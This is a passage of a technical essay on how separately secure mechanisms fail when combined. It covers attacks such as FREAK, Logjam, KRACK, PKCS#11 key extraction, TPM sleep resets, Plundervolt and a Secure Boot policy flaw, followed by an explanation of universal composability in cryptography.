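As in the renegotiation attack, the server attributes something the attacker sent before a handshake to the client that completes the handshake. Merget and colleagues consider Opossum strictly weaker, because the attacker cannot leave a request unfinished for the client to complete. The attacker can still replace a program download with another file from the same site, or log the victim into the attacker's account. The Apache web server handled upgrade requests in a non-standard way, which also let the researchers steal login cookies.

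The basic attack needs no software bug. It works even though browsers never adopted opportunistic HTTP, because only the server has to support it. Few web servers do. Scans found 20,121 servers that supported opportunistic HTTP, and only 539 of them also offered HTTPS under the same domain names. Over three million servers, mostly for mail and files, offered both variants of an affected protocol, but Merget and colleagues expect protocols other than HTTP to be much harder to exploit, because the attacker usually controls only a greeting and not a whole reply.

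Some protocols do not have this problem. In LDAP, which organisations use for staff directories, the two variants behave identically after the handshake. The variants of IMAP, a protocol for reading mail, do differ, but each reply carries its request's identifier, so the client cannot match it to the wrong request. HTTP/1.1 matches replies to requests by order alone, so it lacks this binding. Separate ALPN labels for the two variants would let strict checking work as intended. Merget and colleagues recommend dropping opportunistic TLS where possible. Apache removed the upgrade feature from version 2.4.64, according to a vulnerability listing by Intruder, a security company.

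### Export ciphers: a weak mode beside a strong one

In the 1990s, the United States restricted the export of strong cryptography. SSL and early TLS therefore included weak export modes, which used 512-bit keys for RSA and Diffie-Hellman and 40-bit keys for the ciphers that encrypt the data. The same software could offer both strong and weak modes, and the client and server chose one during the handshake.

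A very early version of SSL had already shown how a weak mode could affect a strong one. Canetti and colleagues describe an attacker who breaks the key of a weak session while the client is still using it. The attacker then opens a strong session with the server under the same key. The server asks for the client's signature on the key and a challenge, and the attacker passes the challenge to the client during a reconnection. The client signs, because nothing in the message shows which session or which strength it is for. Later versions of SSL fixed this by having the client sign a hash of all the previous messages. (Decades later, researchers found a related confusion of modes in SPDM, an attestation protocol for chips.)

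Two attacks in 2015 showed that leftover export modes were dangerous. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015) lists the reasons they had seemed harmless: two modern parties would choose a strong mode, hardly any servers were thought to offer the weak one, and breaking a 512-bit key for every connection was too much work.

Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues reported the first, FREAK, in *A Messy State of the Union*, after testing how TLS software handles the different message sequences that its modes require. A man in the middle changes the client's request for ordinary RSA to one for export RSA. A server that supports export RSA replies with a 512-bit key, signed with its long-term key. Ordinary RSA has no such message, so the client should abort, but software from OpenSSL, Apple and Microsoft accepted the short key. An attacker who factors that key can decrypt the pre-master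 secret. Factoring took hours, but many servers kept the same export key until they restarted, which they rarely did. According to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015), researchers paid about $100 to crack the key used by the National Security Agency's website.

Logjam, the second attack, worked without a client bug. Strong and export Diffie-Hellman messages have the same form and differ only in the size of the prime. The server signed its prime and public value together with the nonces, but not the choice of mode. An attacker could therefore request export mode from the server and pass the signed reply to a client that had asked for strong mode. David Wagner and Bruce Schneier had described a similar reuse of signed key exchange messages in 1996.

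Both sides check the whole transcript, including the choice of mode, at the end of the handshake, but they use a MAC whose key comes from the exchange under attack. An attacker who breaks the exchange quickly enough can forge the MAC. Canetti and colleagues had pointed out the same weakness in a hypothetical repair of early SSL, where authenticating the transcript with the session key does not help if the attacker can break that key.

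The attack was fast because most of the work of breaking a Diffie-Hellman key depends only on the prime and can be done in advance. David Adrian, Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues reported in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that after a week of computation on one 512-bit prime, they could break any key based on that prime in about a minute. About 82% of vulnerable servers used the same prime, so this computation exposed connections to 7% of the million most popular HTTPS sites.

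The export rules harmed people outside their scope, long after the government relaxed them. According to Nadia Heninger's slides, *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*, the rules were loosened in 2000, and 10% of popular sites were vulnerable to FREAK fifteen years later. In both FREAK and Logjam, the victims' connections supported strong cryptography at both ends. DROWN also relied on export ciphers, and Aviram and colleagues blame all three attacks on the deliberate weakening of cryptography.

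But these cases are weak evidence that sound mechanisms fail together, because the export modes were unsound by design. They also do not prove that any government-mandated mode must endanger the modes beside it, because the weakness spread through specific flaws. FREAK relied on a client bug, Logjam on a server signature that did not cover the choice of algorithms, and DROWN on a key shared between protocol versions. In TLS 1.3 the signature does cover that choice, so an attacker can no longer change the mode by breaking a weak key exchange. The cases are even weaker evidence about key escrow, in which a third party keeps copies of strong keys.

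They do show how hard it can be to retire a weak mode. OpenSSL's developers meant to disable SSLv2 by default in 2010 and removed its ciphers from the list that servers offered, but left the protocol's code in place. Until a fix in January 2016, a bug in that code let clients select the ciphers anyway, including export ciphers that an operator had explicitly disabled.

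## How have security features inside devices defeated one another?

Attacks on TLS rearrange messages on a network, but mechanisms inside one device may also share keys, memory, a clock and a power supply. A Wi-Fi client falls between the two, because its handshake takes place over the air but the flaw was in what the device did with the resulting key.

### KRACK: installing a key twice

WPA2, the protocol that has secured most Wi-Fi networks of the past two decades, combines a handshake with a cipher. In the four-message handshake, a client and an access point prove that they share a secret, such as the network's password, and agree on a fresh key. The cipher then encrypts the data with that key. Researchers published a proof in 2005 that the handshake keeps the key secret and confirms both identities. Others had proved that the usual cipher, CCMP, is secure as long as no nonce repeats under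 the same key. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke the combination with an attack called KRACK, which is consistent with both proofs.

CCMP's nonce is a packet counter that starts at zero when the client installs the key and goes up by one with each packet. The client installs the key after receiving the third handshake message, then confirms with the fourth. Radio messages often get lost, so an access point that does not receive the fourth message sends the third again. The client then reinstalls the same key, which resets the counter to zero. An attacker who blocks the fourth message can therefore make the client repeat nonces.

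The cipher turns the key and nonce into a keystream, a string of random-looking bits, and combines it with the message by XOR, an operation that cancels itself out when applied twice. If two messages M₁ and M₂ use the same keystream, their encrypted forms C₁ and C₂ satisfy

C₁ XOR C₂ = M₁ XOR M₂

The keystream cancels out, so anyone who knows or guesses M₁ can calculate M₂. With CCMP, the attacker can read and replay packets. With TKIP and GCMP, the two other ciphers that Wi-Fi allowed, the attacker can also forge them. The key stays secret, as the handshake proof guarantees.

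According to Vanhoef's *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, that proof did not model when a client installs the key. The original standard described how to process certain handshake messages but not when. A later amendment specified when and required clients to accept a repeated third message. Windows and iOS violated the standard by rejecting the repeated message, which protected them from this attack, though not from a similar one on the key for broadcast traffic. Linux and newer versions of Android fared worst. The standard suggested erasing the key from memory after installing it, which is normally a sensible precaution. When the third message arrived again, these systems installed the erased key, which was all zeros.

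Vanhoef was rereading OpenBSD's Wi-Fi code to check a claim in another paper when he wondered what would happen if the function that installs the key ran twice, which led him to the KRACK flaw. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a blog post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, observes that researchers had examined the handshake and the cipher closely, but apparently nobody had examined the two together. Universal composability theory sets out when separate proofs still hold for a combined system. Green also blames the IEEE, the body behind the Wi-Fi standard, for making its specifications hard for outside researchers to get.

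The IEEE's first attempt to ensure that each key is installed only once failed because, like the first fix for TLS renegotiation, it did not account for a third feature. *Release the Kraken* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2018) describes how to bypass the repair using a power-saving feature. A client can receive the broadcast key either in a handshake message or in a message that wakes it from sleep. An attacker could combine the two routes to make the client install a new broadcast key and then reinstall an older one.

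Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, built the first model of WPA2 detailed enough to reproduce KRACK. They found that the 2005 proof left out the properties of the cipher, most of the counters, and the steps that reset those counters. Any one of these simplifications would have hidden the attack. In their model, two rules from Vanhoef and Piessens are enough to keep the keys secret and the handshake authentic. A client must never reset the nonce of a key already in use, and it must delete the broadcast key before going to sleep. Proof software checked most of this automatically in about two hours. The analysis did not settle whether an attacker could still make a client reinstall a broadcast key and so accept replayed broadcasts.

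### PKCS#11: two permitted commands

Banks and certificate authorities keep their most valuable keys in tamper-resistant devices so that someone who breaks into a server cannot copy them. Software on the server can use a key through the device, but refers to it only by a handle, an identifier that does not reveal the key. PKCS#11 is a standard set of commands for such devices, which it calls tokens. Its basic security requirement is that a key marked "sensitive" never leaves the token in readable form.

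The *wrap* command encrypts one key under another so that the owner can back up the encrypted key or move it to a second token. The *decrypt* command decrypts data and returns the result to the application. Both are necessary, and neither exposes a key when used as intended. But the standard allowed the same key to be used for both commands, and a wrapped key looks like any other encrypted data. A token could therefore decrypt a wrapped key as if it were ordinary data and return it in readable form.

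Clulow (2003) discovered the problem. Two years earlier, Mike Bond and Ross Anderson had attacked cash machines and prepayment meters by sending their security processors valid commands in an unexpected order, and Clulow applied the same approach to PKCS#11. Künnemann (2015) notes that even a faithful implementation of the standard violates a guarantee the standard makes, so testing a token for conformity would not have revealed the flaw. The interface's original purpose may help explain the flaw. Clulow recounts that the designers wanted a standard way for applications to communicate with portable devices and share them, not a general interface to security services.

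The underlying cause is a key shared between operations without domain separation, as in the smart card that signed both logins and contracts. A token can prevent any key from both wrapping and decrypting, but it must enforce this for the key's whole life, or an application could assign the two roles one after the other. Centenaro and Focardi, in *Fixing PKCS#11 by key-diversification*, instead derive a different key for each operation from the one the token stores, so decrypting with the data key does not undo wrapping. The weakness persisted for years after Clulow's paper, and Centenaro and Focardi describe the state of the art in PKCS#11 tokens as "rather poor".

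### A security chip that forgot while it slept

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip, common in business computers, that stores measurements of the software that starts the machine. Software cannot write to the TPM's measurement registers directly. It can only *extend* them:

new value = hash(old value followed by measurement)

A TPM register reaches a particular value only if it starts cleared and receives the same measurements in the same order. Each program measures the next one before running it, so the TPM records any altered program before that program can interfere. The TPM can sign the register values for remote attestation. It can also lock a secret, such as a disk-encryption key, and release it only when the registers hold approved values.

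This works only if the registers cannot be cleared without restarting the machine, since a restart runs trusted firmware that takes the first measurement. Sleep mode broke that assumption by cutting power to the TPM and nearly everything else except main memory. Before the machine sleeps, the operating system is supposed to tell the TPM to save its registers, and when the machine wakes, the firmware tells the TPM to restore them. The operating system is thus responsible for preserving evidence about itself, and an operating system that an attacker has altered can skip the save.

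Under the TPM 1.2 specification, a missing save put the chip into a failure mode until the next restart. TPM 2.0 instead returned an error and left the firmware to take "corrective action", which the specification did not explain in detail. On some machines, the TPM then started again with cleared registers while the altered operating system was still running from memory. That system could enter the measurements of approved software and pass attestation.

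Han, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *A Bad Dream*, found the flaw by comparing the two versions of the specification, noticing that the rules for waking had changed, and testing real computers. They could clear the registers on all six machines with TPM 2.0, from four manufacturers, and on none of the five with TPM 1.2. With the same firmware version, one Dell model was vulnerable with the newer TPM and safe with the older one. On one of the six vulnerable machines, the researchers could not reproduce the genuine values because its firmware departed from the standard in what it measured. Deviations from the standard also happened to hinder the KRACK attack on Windows and iOS.

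The official description of the flaw, in OpenCVE's *CVE-2018-6622* (2018), attributes it to "a certain realistic interpretation of an obscure portion" of the specification. Han and colleagues recommended that TPM 2.0 adopt the older failure mode, and that the specifications protect the start-up log, from which an attacker can copy genuine measurements. Meanwhile, each manufacturer had to patch its own firmware, as Intel and Dell were doing when the paper appeared. Some owners could disable sleep mode. A later presentation by Han's group, *BitLeaker*, reported that the flaw also affects TPMs that run as firmware instead of on a separate chip.

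Han and colleagues found a second sleep attack, which was closer to an ordinary bug. The program tboot measures an operating system as it launches, but its measurements did not cover some of the pointers that control tboot's own behaviour. A patch to tboot alone fixed this.

### Faults caused by power management

Processors save energy by adjusting their clock frequency and supply voltage to the workload. At each frequency, a processor works correctly only within a certain range of voltages. If the clock is too fast for the voltage, some circuits do not finish in time and the processor may compute a wrong result.

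Many devices let the operating system control the processor's clock speed and voltage. This seemed safe when bad settings could only crash the operating system's own machine. But many processors also contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. A TEE is supposed to withstand a malicious operating system, yet it runs on the same circuits, with the same clock and voltage. Its access controls worked as designed, but they depended on the processor computing correctly, and the operating system could use these settings to cause errors.

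With some ciphers, an attacker can work out the secret key by comparing a correct result with a faulty one, and a single wrong bit can be enough. In *CLKSCREW*, Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo (2017) used faults to extract keys from TrustZone, the TEE in many ARM processors. They also loaded code into it that they had signed themselves, since a fault can make a signature check give the wrong result. They presented their work as the first to examine the security of energy management, and urged designers to revisit such systems.

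Two years later, in *Plundervolt*, Murdock, Oswald and colleagues did the same to SGX, Intel's TEE, through an undocumented interface for changing the processor's voltage. They reported the attack to Intel in June 2019. In December, The Hacker News (2019) reported that Intel had responded with updates to the processor's microcode (its built-in low-level instructions) and the machine's firmware that lock the voltage to its default setting. As a result, owners of updated machines can no longer lower the voltage to save energy.

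CLKSCREW was harder to repair because energy management on those devices depended on software control. Adrian Colyer, in a summary of the paper also titled *CLKSCREW*, called it the "hardest to fix security issue I've seen in a long time". The general remedy is a hardware limit that rejects unsafe pairs of frequency and voltage, even when the operating system requests them.

### Secure Boot: a new policy and an old boot manager

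Secure Boot is meant to let a computer start only approved software. The firmware checks the signature on the boot manager, the program that loads the operating system, and the boot manager checks the signature on what it loads. On some devices, such as Windows phones and Windows RT tablets, owners cannot turn Secure Boot off. According to the news site SecurityWeek, configuration changes on these devices are made through *policies*, signed files that the boot manager reads from the firmware's storage. A policy can, for instance, permit test-signing, which lets developers run software without Microsoft's signature.

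While developing a 2016 update to Windows 10, Microsoft introduced *supplemental* policies, which a new boot manager merges with an existing base policy. Older boot managers did not recognize supplemental policies and loaded them as complete ones, without the base policy's restrictions, so an attacker could turn on test-signing. Redmondmag's *Windows PC Secure Boot Compromise* (2016) quotes the people who found the flaw as saying that an attacker could "just replace a later bootmgr with an earlier one". The older boot manager and the policy both had valid Microsoft signatures, but nothing checked that they were made to work together.

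The problem was a design error in how boot managers handled policies, according to the security commentator Steve Gibson, cited by the Microsoft news site OnMSFT. The finders, who go by my123 and slipstream, likened the policy to a "golden key", but the phrase was misleading because no master key had leaked.

Microsoft's accounts differ on how exposed users were. In a security bulletin, Microsoft (2016) rated the flaw important for all supported editions of Windows 8.1, Windows 10 and two server versions, and said an attacker needed either administrator rights or physical access. A Microsoft spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the finders' technique required both and did not apply to desktop or enterprise PCs (*'Secure Boot'-Enabled Windows Devices May Be Permanently Vulnerable Due To 'Golden Key'*, 2016). The statements may be compatible, because the bulletin covers the flaw in general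 and the spokesperson described one way to exploit it.

Microsoft issued patches in July and August 2016 that blacklisted the dangerous files. But a blacklist works only if the boot manager checks it, and an older one may not. Microsoft could have avoided the problem by signing supplemental policies with a new key or label, so that older boot managers would reject them. Rollback protection, a more general defence, uses a stored version number to stop a device from loading older firmware. Applied to the boot manager, it would have blocked the swap to an older version.

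### Shared circuits, mixed versions and parts nobody can patch

Engineers reviewing a protocol can list its messages and keys, but the physical connections between parts of a device often appear in no interface specification. In the Rowhammer attack, for example, a program reads some memory rows so rapidly that cells in neighbouring rows lose their charge, which changes data that the program has no permission to write. Intel designed SGX to treat main memory as untrusted and encrypt what it stores there. But according to a shorter article on *Plundervolt*, lowering the voltage causes faults inside the processor, where memory encryption offers no protection.

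Old versions are also harder to retire from devices than from a network. A web server can stop accepting an old version of TLS in a single update, but an old boot manager remains validly signed, and copies on installation discs and recovery drives can still run on each device until its firmware is set to reject them. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes*, guidance on a different boot flaw from 2023, warns that a device that has revoked old boot managers may not start from its existing recovery media. Revocation also relies on the device's firmware to update its lists of trusted and revoked software. Rollback protection can likewise block a legitimate return to an older version when an update goes wrong.

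Updates cannot fix some weaknesses. Intel's fix for Plundervolt locked the software interface that controls the voltage, but researchers with physical access to a machine later reproduced the attack by controlling the supply voltage directly. They recovered secret keys from code running inside SGX, and Intel's update could not stop them because they did not use the locked interface. This matters little to most owners, who have no reason to attack their own computers, but it matters more for controls such as chip licensing, which may be meant to restrain the person holding the device.

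## What does universal composability guarantee, and when does it apply?

Before the KRACK attack, researchers had separately proved Wi-Fi's handshake and its cipher secure. Separate proofs help with a combined system only if the properties they establish still hold in it. Some natural properties do not, as computer scientists found in the 1980s while designing military computers that handled both secret and unclassified data.

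### Two secure systems that leak when connected

Daryl McCullough described the problem in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report McCullough co-wrote, gives a full counterexample.

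The definition divides messages into high-level ones, which are secret, and low-level ones, which anyone may see. A system counts as secure if nothing a low-level user sees can rule out any sequence of high-level inputs. This extends noninterference, an older property, to systems whose inputs do not fully determine their outputs.

System A receives high-level messages and can send its own at any time. At some point it sends the low-level message "stop", followed by "odd" or "even", depending on how many high-level messages it has sent and received. This last message reveals nothing about the inputs, because A could have changed it by sending one more high-level message. System B works the same way, except that it receives "stop" from outside.

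An engineer now connects the two systems so that A sends its high-level messages and its "stop" to B, and B sends its high-level messages to A. Each message between them adds one to both counts, and both counts end at the same "stop". Suppose three messages pass between them and one more reaches A from outside. A counts four and reports "even", while B counts three and reports "odd". A low-level user who sees different answers knows that at least one high-level message came from outside.

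That is a small leak, but Brackin and colleagues note that it is not hard to combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one. They trace the failure to B's response when a high-level input arrives just before "stop". The input changes B's answer, and B has no time to send a message that would hide the change. A stronger property, restrictiveness, requires a system to respond to a low-level input in the same way whether or not a high-level input came just before it. Any system built by connecting restrictive systems is also restrictive.

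Messages between A and B also run in a loop. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is preserved when systems are connected without such feedback. JSFlow, Jif and several other modern tools check programs for leaks, but *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* (Rafnsson and Sabelfeld) shows that two programs can each satisfy the condition these tools enforce and still leak when they run in parallel.

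### Copying a sealed bid

An attacker can use what it learns in one run of a cryptographic protocol to break another. Canetti's 2006 tutorial, *Security and Composition of Cryptographic Protocols*, gives the example of a sealed-bid auction. Each bidder publishes a commitment, which hides the bid and prevents the bidder from later revealing a different one. When bidding closes, everyone opens their commitments to reveal the bids, and the highest bid wins.

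In a well-known scheme by Torben Pedersen, everyone knows two numbers, g and h. To commit to a bid x, a bidder picks a random number r and publishes

c = gˣ × hʳ

The arithmetic takes place in a large mathematical group, but remainders after division by 23 are enough to show the idea. Let g = 2 and h = 3, and suppose an honest bidder bids 4 and picks r = 3. Then 2⁴ × 3³ = 432, which leaves a remainder of 18, so the bidder publishes 18. To open the commitment, the bidder reveals 4 and 3, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

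A cheating bidder multiplies the honest bidder's commitment, 18, by g = 2 and publishes the remainder modulo 23, which is 13, without knowing what bid it contains. Once the honest bidder has revealed 4 and 3, the cheat reveals 5 and 3. These pass the check because 2⁵ × 3³ = 864 also leaves 13. The cheat can outbid the honest bidder by one every time.

The commitment scheme's guarantees held, since the honest bid stayed hidden until its owner opened it and nobody changed a bid. But the auction also needed the bids to be independent of each other, which is not an issue when there is only one commitment.

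*Non-malleable* commitments prevent this kind of copying, but the usual definition covers only commitments made under the same scheme. Canetti describes a cheat who announces a second scheme, in which people commit to x by committing to x − 1 under the first. The cheat then copies the honest bidder's commitment unchanged, and under the second scheme it opens to a bid one higher.

A later step can also undermine an earlier one. Suppose two parties agree on a key using a secure protocol, with an added rule that they answer "yes" or "no" to anyone who sends them a guess at the key. The rule is harmless by itself because nobody can guess the key. But if one party then encrypts either "buy" or "sell" by XORing it with the key, an attacker can XOR the encrypted message with "buy" and send the result as a guess. If the answer is "yes", the message was "buy" and the attacker also has the key; otherwise,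 the message was "sell". According to Canetti, some prominent definitions of secure key exchange did not rule out this weakness.

### Real and ideal runs

Adding requirements one at a time, such as independence for commitments or a ban on answering guesses for key exchange, might still miss what the next application needs. In 1987 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson suggested a more general approach, which compares a protocol with an imaginary trusted party that does the same job perfectly. *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001; journal version 2020) developed this into a framework, usually called UC, whose guarantees still hold when protocols are combined.

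The imaginary trusted party is called an ideal functionality. For commitments, the committer privately sends it a value, and it notifies the receiver only that the committer has committed to something. When the committer asks to open the commitment, the functionality sends the receiver the value. It serves only as the standard for real protocols, so nobody needs to build it.

The framework compares two runs:

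| | Real run | Ideal run |
|---|---|---|
| Who performs the task | The parties, using protocol π | The ideal functionality F; the parties only pass inputs to it and outputs from it |
| Attacker | An adversary A, which interferes with π | A simulator S, which can interfere only as far as F allows |
| Everything else | An environment E, which chooses the inputs, sees the outputs and talks to A | The same environment, which talks to S |

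The environment stands for whatever surrounds the protocol, including users, other protocols, other copies of the same protocol and their attackers. At the end it outputs one bit, which is its guess about which run it was in. Protocol π *UC-realises* F if

for every A there is an S such that for every E: EXEC(π, A, E) ≈ EXEC(F, S, E)

EXEC is the environment's output, which is random because the programs make random choices. The sign ≈ means that the probability that the environment outputs 1 is almost the same in both runs. The difference must be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as the key length n grows. All the programs must also run in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, so the adversary cannot try every key.

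For every adversary there is a simulator such that no environment can distinguish the real run from the ideal one. The simulator has no access to the secrets that F protects. If it can still imitate everything the adversary would have shown the environment, the adversary cannot have learned those secrets. The parties' outputs must also look the same in both runs, so the protocol π must give correct results as well as keep secrets.

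Canetti lets the environment communicate with the adversary after every message, whereas earlier definitions allowed this only before and after the protocol. The change matters in the auction, where the cheat takes a commitment from one run and uses it in another before either has finished. The change also makes proofs harder. Many older proofs had the simulator *rewind* the adversary, restarting it from an earlier point to see how it would respond to a different message. In the UC framework the simulator would have to rewind the environment too, which it cannot do.

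The universal composability (UC) definition is strict, but a weaker one would lose part of the guarantee. Canetti shows that any protocol that can securely replace an ideal functionality inside every larger protocol must meet the UC definition. This holds even if the larger protocol only has to be secure in the older, weaker sense.

### Replacing the ideal with the real

Suppose a larger protocol ρ uses one or more copies of the ideal functionality F, and π UC-realises F. Let ρ[F→π] be ρ with each copy of F replaced by a run of π. By the composition theorem, for every adversary against ρ[F→π] there is a simulator against ρ such that no environment can distinguish the two executions. So if ρ performs a task securely, ρ[F→π] does too.

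Canetti's proof works as follows when there is one copy of F:

1. Take the simplest adversary against π, which only carries messages between π and the environment. Since π UC-realises F, this adversary has a simulator, S₁.
2. Given any adversary A against the combined protocol, build a simulator that runs A internally. Whenever A tries to interact with π, S₁ answers in its place.
3. Suppose some environment could tell this simulation from the real thing. Then combine that environment with the rest of ρ to make one larger environment. The larger environment could tell π from F, which contradicts the assumption that π UC-realises F.

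The third step works because the definition covers every environment, including one that contains the rest of the system. If there are several copies of F, the proof replaces them one at a time. With 100 copies, at least one replacement must account for at least a hundredth of any difference between the first version and the last. That would again be enough to tell π from F.

In an auction with ideal commitments, a cheating bidder must give the functionality an actual number while knowing only that the honest bidder has committed to something, so there is nothing to copy. By the composition theorem, the attack also fails, except with negligible probability, with any protocol that UC-realises commitment.

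Pedersen's commitment scheme is not universally composable. The environment can choose a number, commit to it, and have the adversary pass the commitment on as its own. In the ideal run, the simulator would have to give the functionality the committed number, but it cannot work out the number because Pedersen's commitments hide their contents perfectly.

The theorem also carries over any weakness in the ideal functionality. In Canetti's framework, designers represent an acceptable leak by having the functionality give the information to the adversary. An ideal channel modelled on TLS would therefore reveal the length of each message. A browser that compressed a cookie with an attacker's text and sent the result over this channel would still be open to CRIME. A composable proof for the encryption would not have prevented the attack, but an analysis of compression over the ideal channel could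 have revealed it.

### Commitment needs trusted setup

Many common protocols already meet the UC definition. According to Canetti, the definition for digital signatures is essentially equivalent to the standard requirement that nobody can forge a signature, even after seeing signatures on messages of their choice. IKEv2, the current version of the Internet Key Exchange protocol, UC-realises ideal key exchange. UC-secure protocols exist for practically any task if most of the participants are honest.

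Canetti and Fischlin proved in *Universally Composable Commitments* (2001) that no protocol can UC-realise commitment between a committer and a receiver who distrust each other and have no outside help.

When the committer is dishonest, the simulator would have to *extract* the value from the commitment so that it can give the value to the ideal functionality. When the committer is honest, the simulator would have to produce a fake commitment before it knows the value, and later open it to whatever the value turns out to be. A simulator that has only the messages and cannot rewind is in the same position as an ordinary receiver. If it could extract the value, a dishonest receiver could run the same program and read every commitment before it is opened.

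Canetti and Fischlin avoid this with a *common reference string*, which someone draws at random from a prescribed distribution and gives to all parties. In the ideal run, the simulator chooses the string, so it can plant a trapdoor, hidden information that lets it extract values and open fake commitments. In the real run, nobody should have the trapdoor, because it would let them do the same. Whoever generates the string must therefore be trusted not to keep one.

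Other kinds of setup also work. Canetti describes one in which parties register public keys with an authority and show they have the matching private keys. A second kind relies on known limits on message delays and differences between clocks. Another approach weakens the definition by allowing the simulator far more computing time than the adversary. This removes the need for trusted setup, but the result is meaningful only if the surrounding protocol could withstand an attacker with that much time. Some protocols that meet the weaker definition fail completely when two copies run together.

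### Shared keys and public setup

The basic theorem also assumes that different runs share no state. Each copy of a protocol must have its own keys, and its internal parts may not serve any other protocol. Real systems routinely break this rule. For example, a web server signs thousands of handshakes with one key. Kuesters and Tuengerthal (2008) point out in *Joint State Theorems for Public-Key Encryption and Digital Signature Functionalities* that, if designers followed the basic theorem literally, the parties would have to generate new signing keys for every session.

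*Universal Composition with Joint State* (Canetti and Rabin, 2003) extended the theorem to such cases. Several runs can share a component if it behaves like a set of independent copies, one for each run. A signing key can meet this condition if everything it signs includes the session's unique identifier and each session rejects signatures with any other identifier. This is a form of domain separation, and the proof no longer holds if even one old mail server uses the same key to sign without identifiers.

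The joint-state theorem therefore covers only protocols designed to share a component. A reference string or a directory of public keys is usually open to everyone, including people who design malicious protocols. In *Universally Composable Security with Global Setup* (2007), Canetti, Dodis and colleagues found that the original definition does not handle this properly because it treats the setup as private to one run. They give two examples of the consequences.

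The first example concerns deniability. If A proves something to B through an ideal functionality, B has no evidence to show anyone else afterwards. Some protocols that satisfy the UC definition, however, leave B with a record that would convince a third party, who can check it against the same public string. The second example, from Canetti and Fischlin's paper, shows that two protocols with UC proofs can undermine each other through a shared setup. One of their commitment protocols UC-realises a single commitment, but if two runs use the same string, an attacker can turn one commitment into a related one, as in the auction.

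Canetti, Dodis and colleagues repair the definition by giving the environment direct access to the setup, so the simulator cannot choose the reference string or plant a trapdoor in it. However, no two-party protocol can realise commitment under the new definition if the setup provides only public information. Commitment is possible if the setup can also give individual parties private keys. For example, a trusted authority can register each party's public key once, for use in every protocol, and ensure that the party has access to the matching private key.

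Even then, designers cannot always replace an ideal global setup with a real one. For instance, the designers of a protocol that relies on an ideal public ledger might want to use Bitcoin instead. *On the (Ir)Replaceability of Global Setups* (2021) showed that a proof that Bitcoin realises the ledger does not by itself justify the swap, because the original composition theorem covers a component inside one protocol and other protocols also use the ledger.

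### Why TLS 1.2 did not fit

A modular proof of TLS would first show that the handshake realises an ideal functionality that gives both sides a fresh random key, and then show that the encryption is secure with such a key. But in TLS 1.2 the handshake and the encryption overlap, because each side encrypts its Finished message, which completes the handshake, with the same keys that later protect the application's data.

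An environment can use this overlap to tell the real run from the ideal one. It receives the session key as the handshake's output and uses it to try to decrypt the Finished message it saw on the network. This works in the real run. In the ideal run, the functionality picks the key at random and does not give it to the simulator, so the simulator cannot produce a Finished message that decrypts correctly. Like the "yes" or "no" rule in the key-exchange example, the handshake provides a way to test a key. This prevents a proof in two independent parts, but it does not let an attacker break TLS, since a real attacker has no candidate key to test. Cryptographers therefore had to analyse the handshake and the encryption as one unit. TLS 1.3 uses separate keys for handshake messages and application data, which makes a modular proof much easier.

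Session identifiers caused another problem. The composition theorems assume that the parties agree on a unique identifier before a session begins. Kuesters and Tuengerthal (2011), in *Composition Theorems Without Pre-Established Session Identifiers*, note that protocols in real use typically do not do this, at least not in the way the theorems require. They proved versions of the theorems that do not need the identifiers. (SPDM, the chip attestation protocol, has its own difficulties with composition theorems.)

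### Processors that sign what they run

Remote attestation depends on a shared key too. A processor may use the same attestation key to prove to a bank that it is running the bank's program and to a game company that it is running an approved game. *Formal abstractions for attested execution secure processors* (Pass, Shi and Tramèr, 2017) therefore models these processors as a global setup. A party with a processor can load a program into a protected area, run it, and get back the output with a signature covering the program and the output. Anyone with the manufacturer's public key can check the signature. The signing key is shared across all protocols, so the simulator cannot replace it with one of its own.

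Deniability is again a concern because a person who receives a signed output can show it to others as evidence that some genuine processor ran that program. An ideal functionality would leave no such evidence, so a protocol meant to match the ideal has to control what its signed outputs reveal.

In this model, Pass and colleagues can also use such processors to build a program that anyone can run without learning how it works, and that remembers earlier runs. Software alone cannot do this, even if one assumes a perfect method for hiding how programs work, and adding hardware tokens that have no memory does not make it possible.

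When two parties compute jointly on their private data, what can be guaranteed depends on who has a processor. For example, two companies may want to learn which made the higher offer without revealing either offer. A computation is *fair* if neither side can get the result and stop the other from getting it.

| Who has a processor | Composable two-party computation | Fair two-party computation of any function |
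|---|---|---|
| Both parties | Possible | Possible if the processors have trusted clocks; impossible without them |
| Only one party | Impossible without further setup | Impossible, even with a trusted clock |

The obstacle in the second row resembles the one that Canetti and Fischlin found. The simulator may use a processor only as the dishonest party could. If that party has no processor, the simulator has no advantage over an ordinary participant, so a real opponent could also extract any secret that the simulator could. Pass and colleagues show that, with a small amount of additional trusted setup, a server with a processor can carry out composable joint computations for clients without one.

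Remote attestation often involves only one processor, since a verifier usually checks reports on an ordinary computer. Despite the impossibility result, the verifier can still confirm which program produced an output using only the public key. But a composable guarantee about secret inputs from both sides requires more than a processor on one side and a valid signature.

### Proofs that a computer checks

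Composable proofs are long, and people make mistakes in them. Canetti left it to others to develop programming languages in which computers could check such proofs. The work for automatic tools grows very quickly with the number of messages and sessions, but the composition theorem should help by letting them check one small protocol at a time and combine the results.

Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues (2026) developed Cerisier, a modular, computer-checked program logic (a set of rules for proving what programs do). It covers systems that mix trusted code, untrusted code, and code that other parts trust only after it has proved its identity through attestation. A developer can verify a protected program and the client that relies on it separately, then combine the proofs into a guarantee about the whole system. According to Rousseau and colleagues, no earlier formal verification technique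 could do this. Cerisier does not use the UC framework, so its guarantees concern the behaviour of software and do not replace proofs about the underlying cryptography.

### Leaks and faults outside the model

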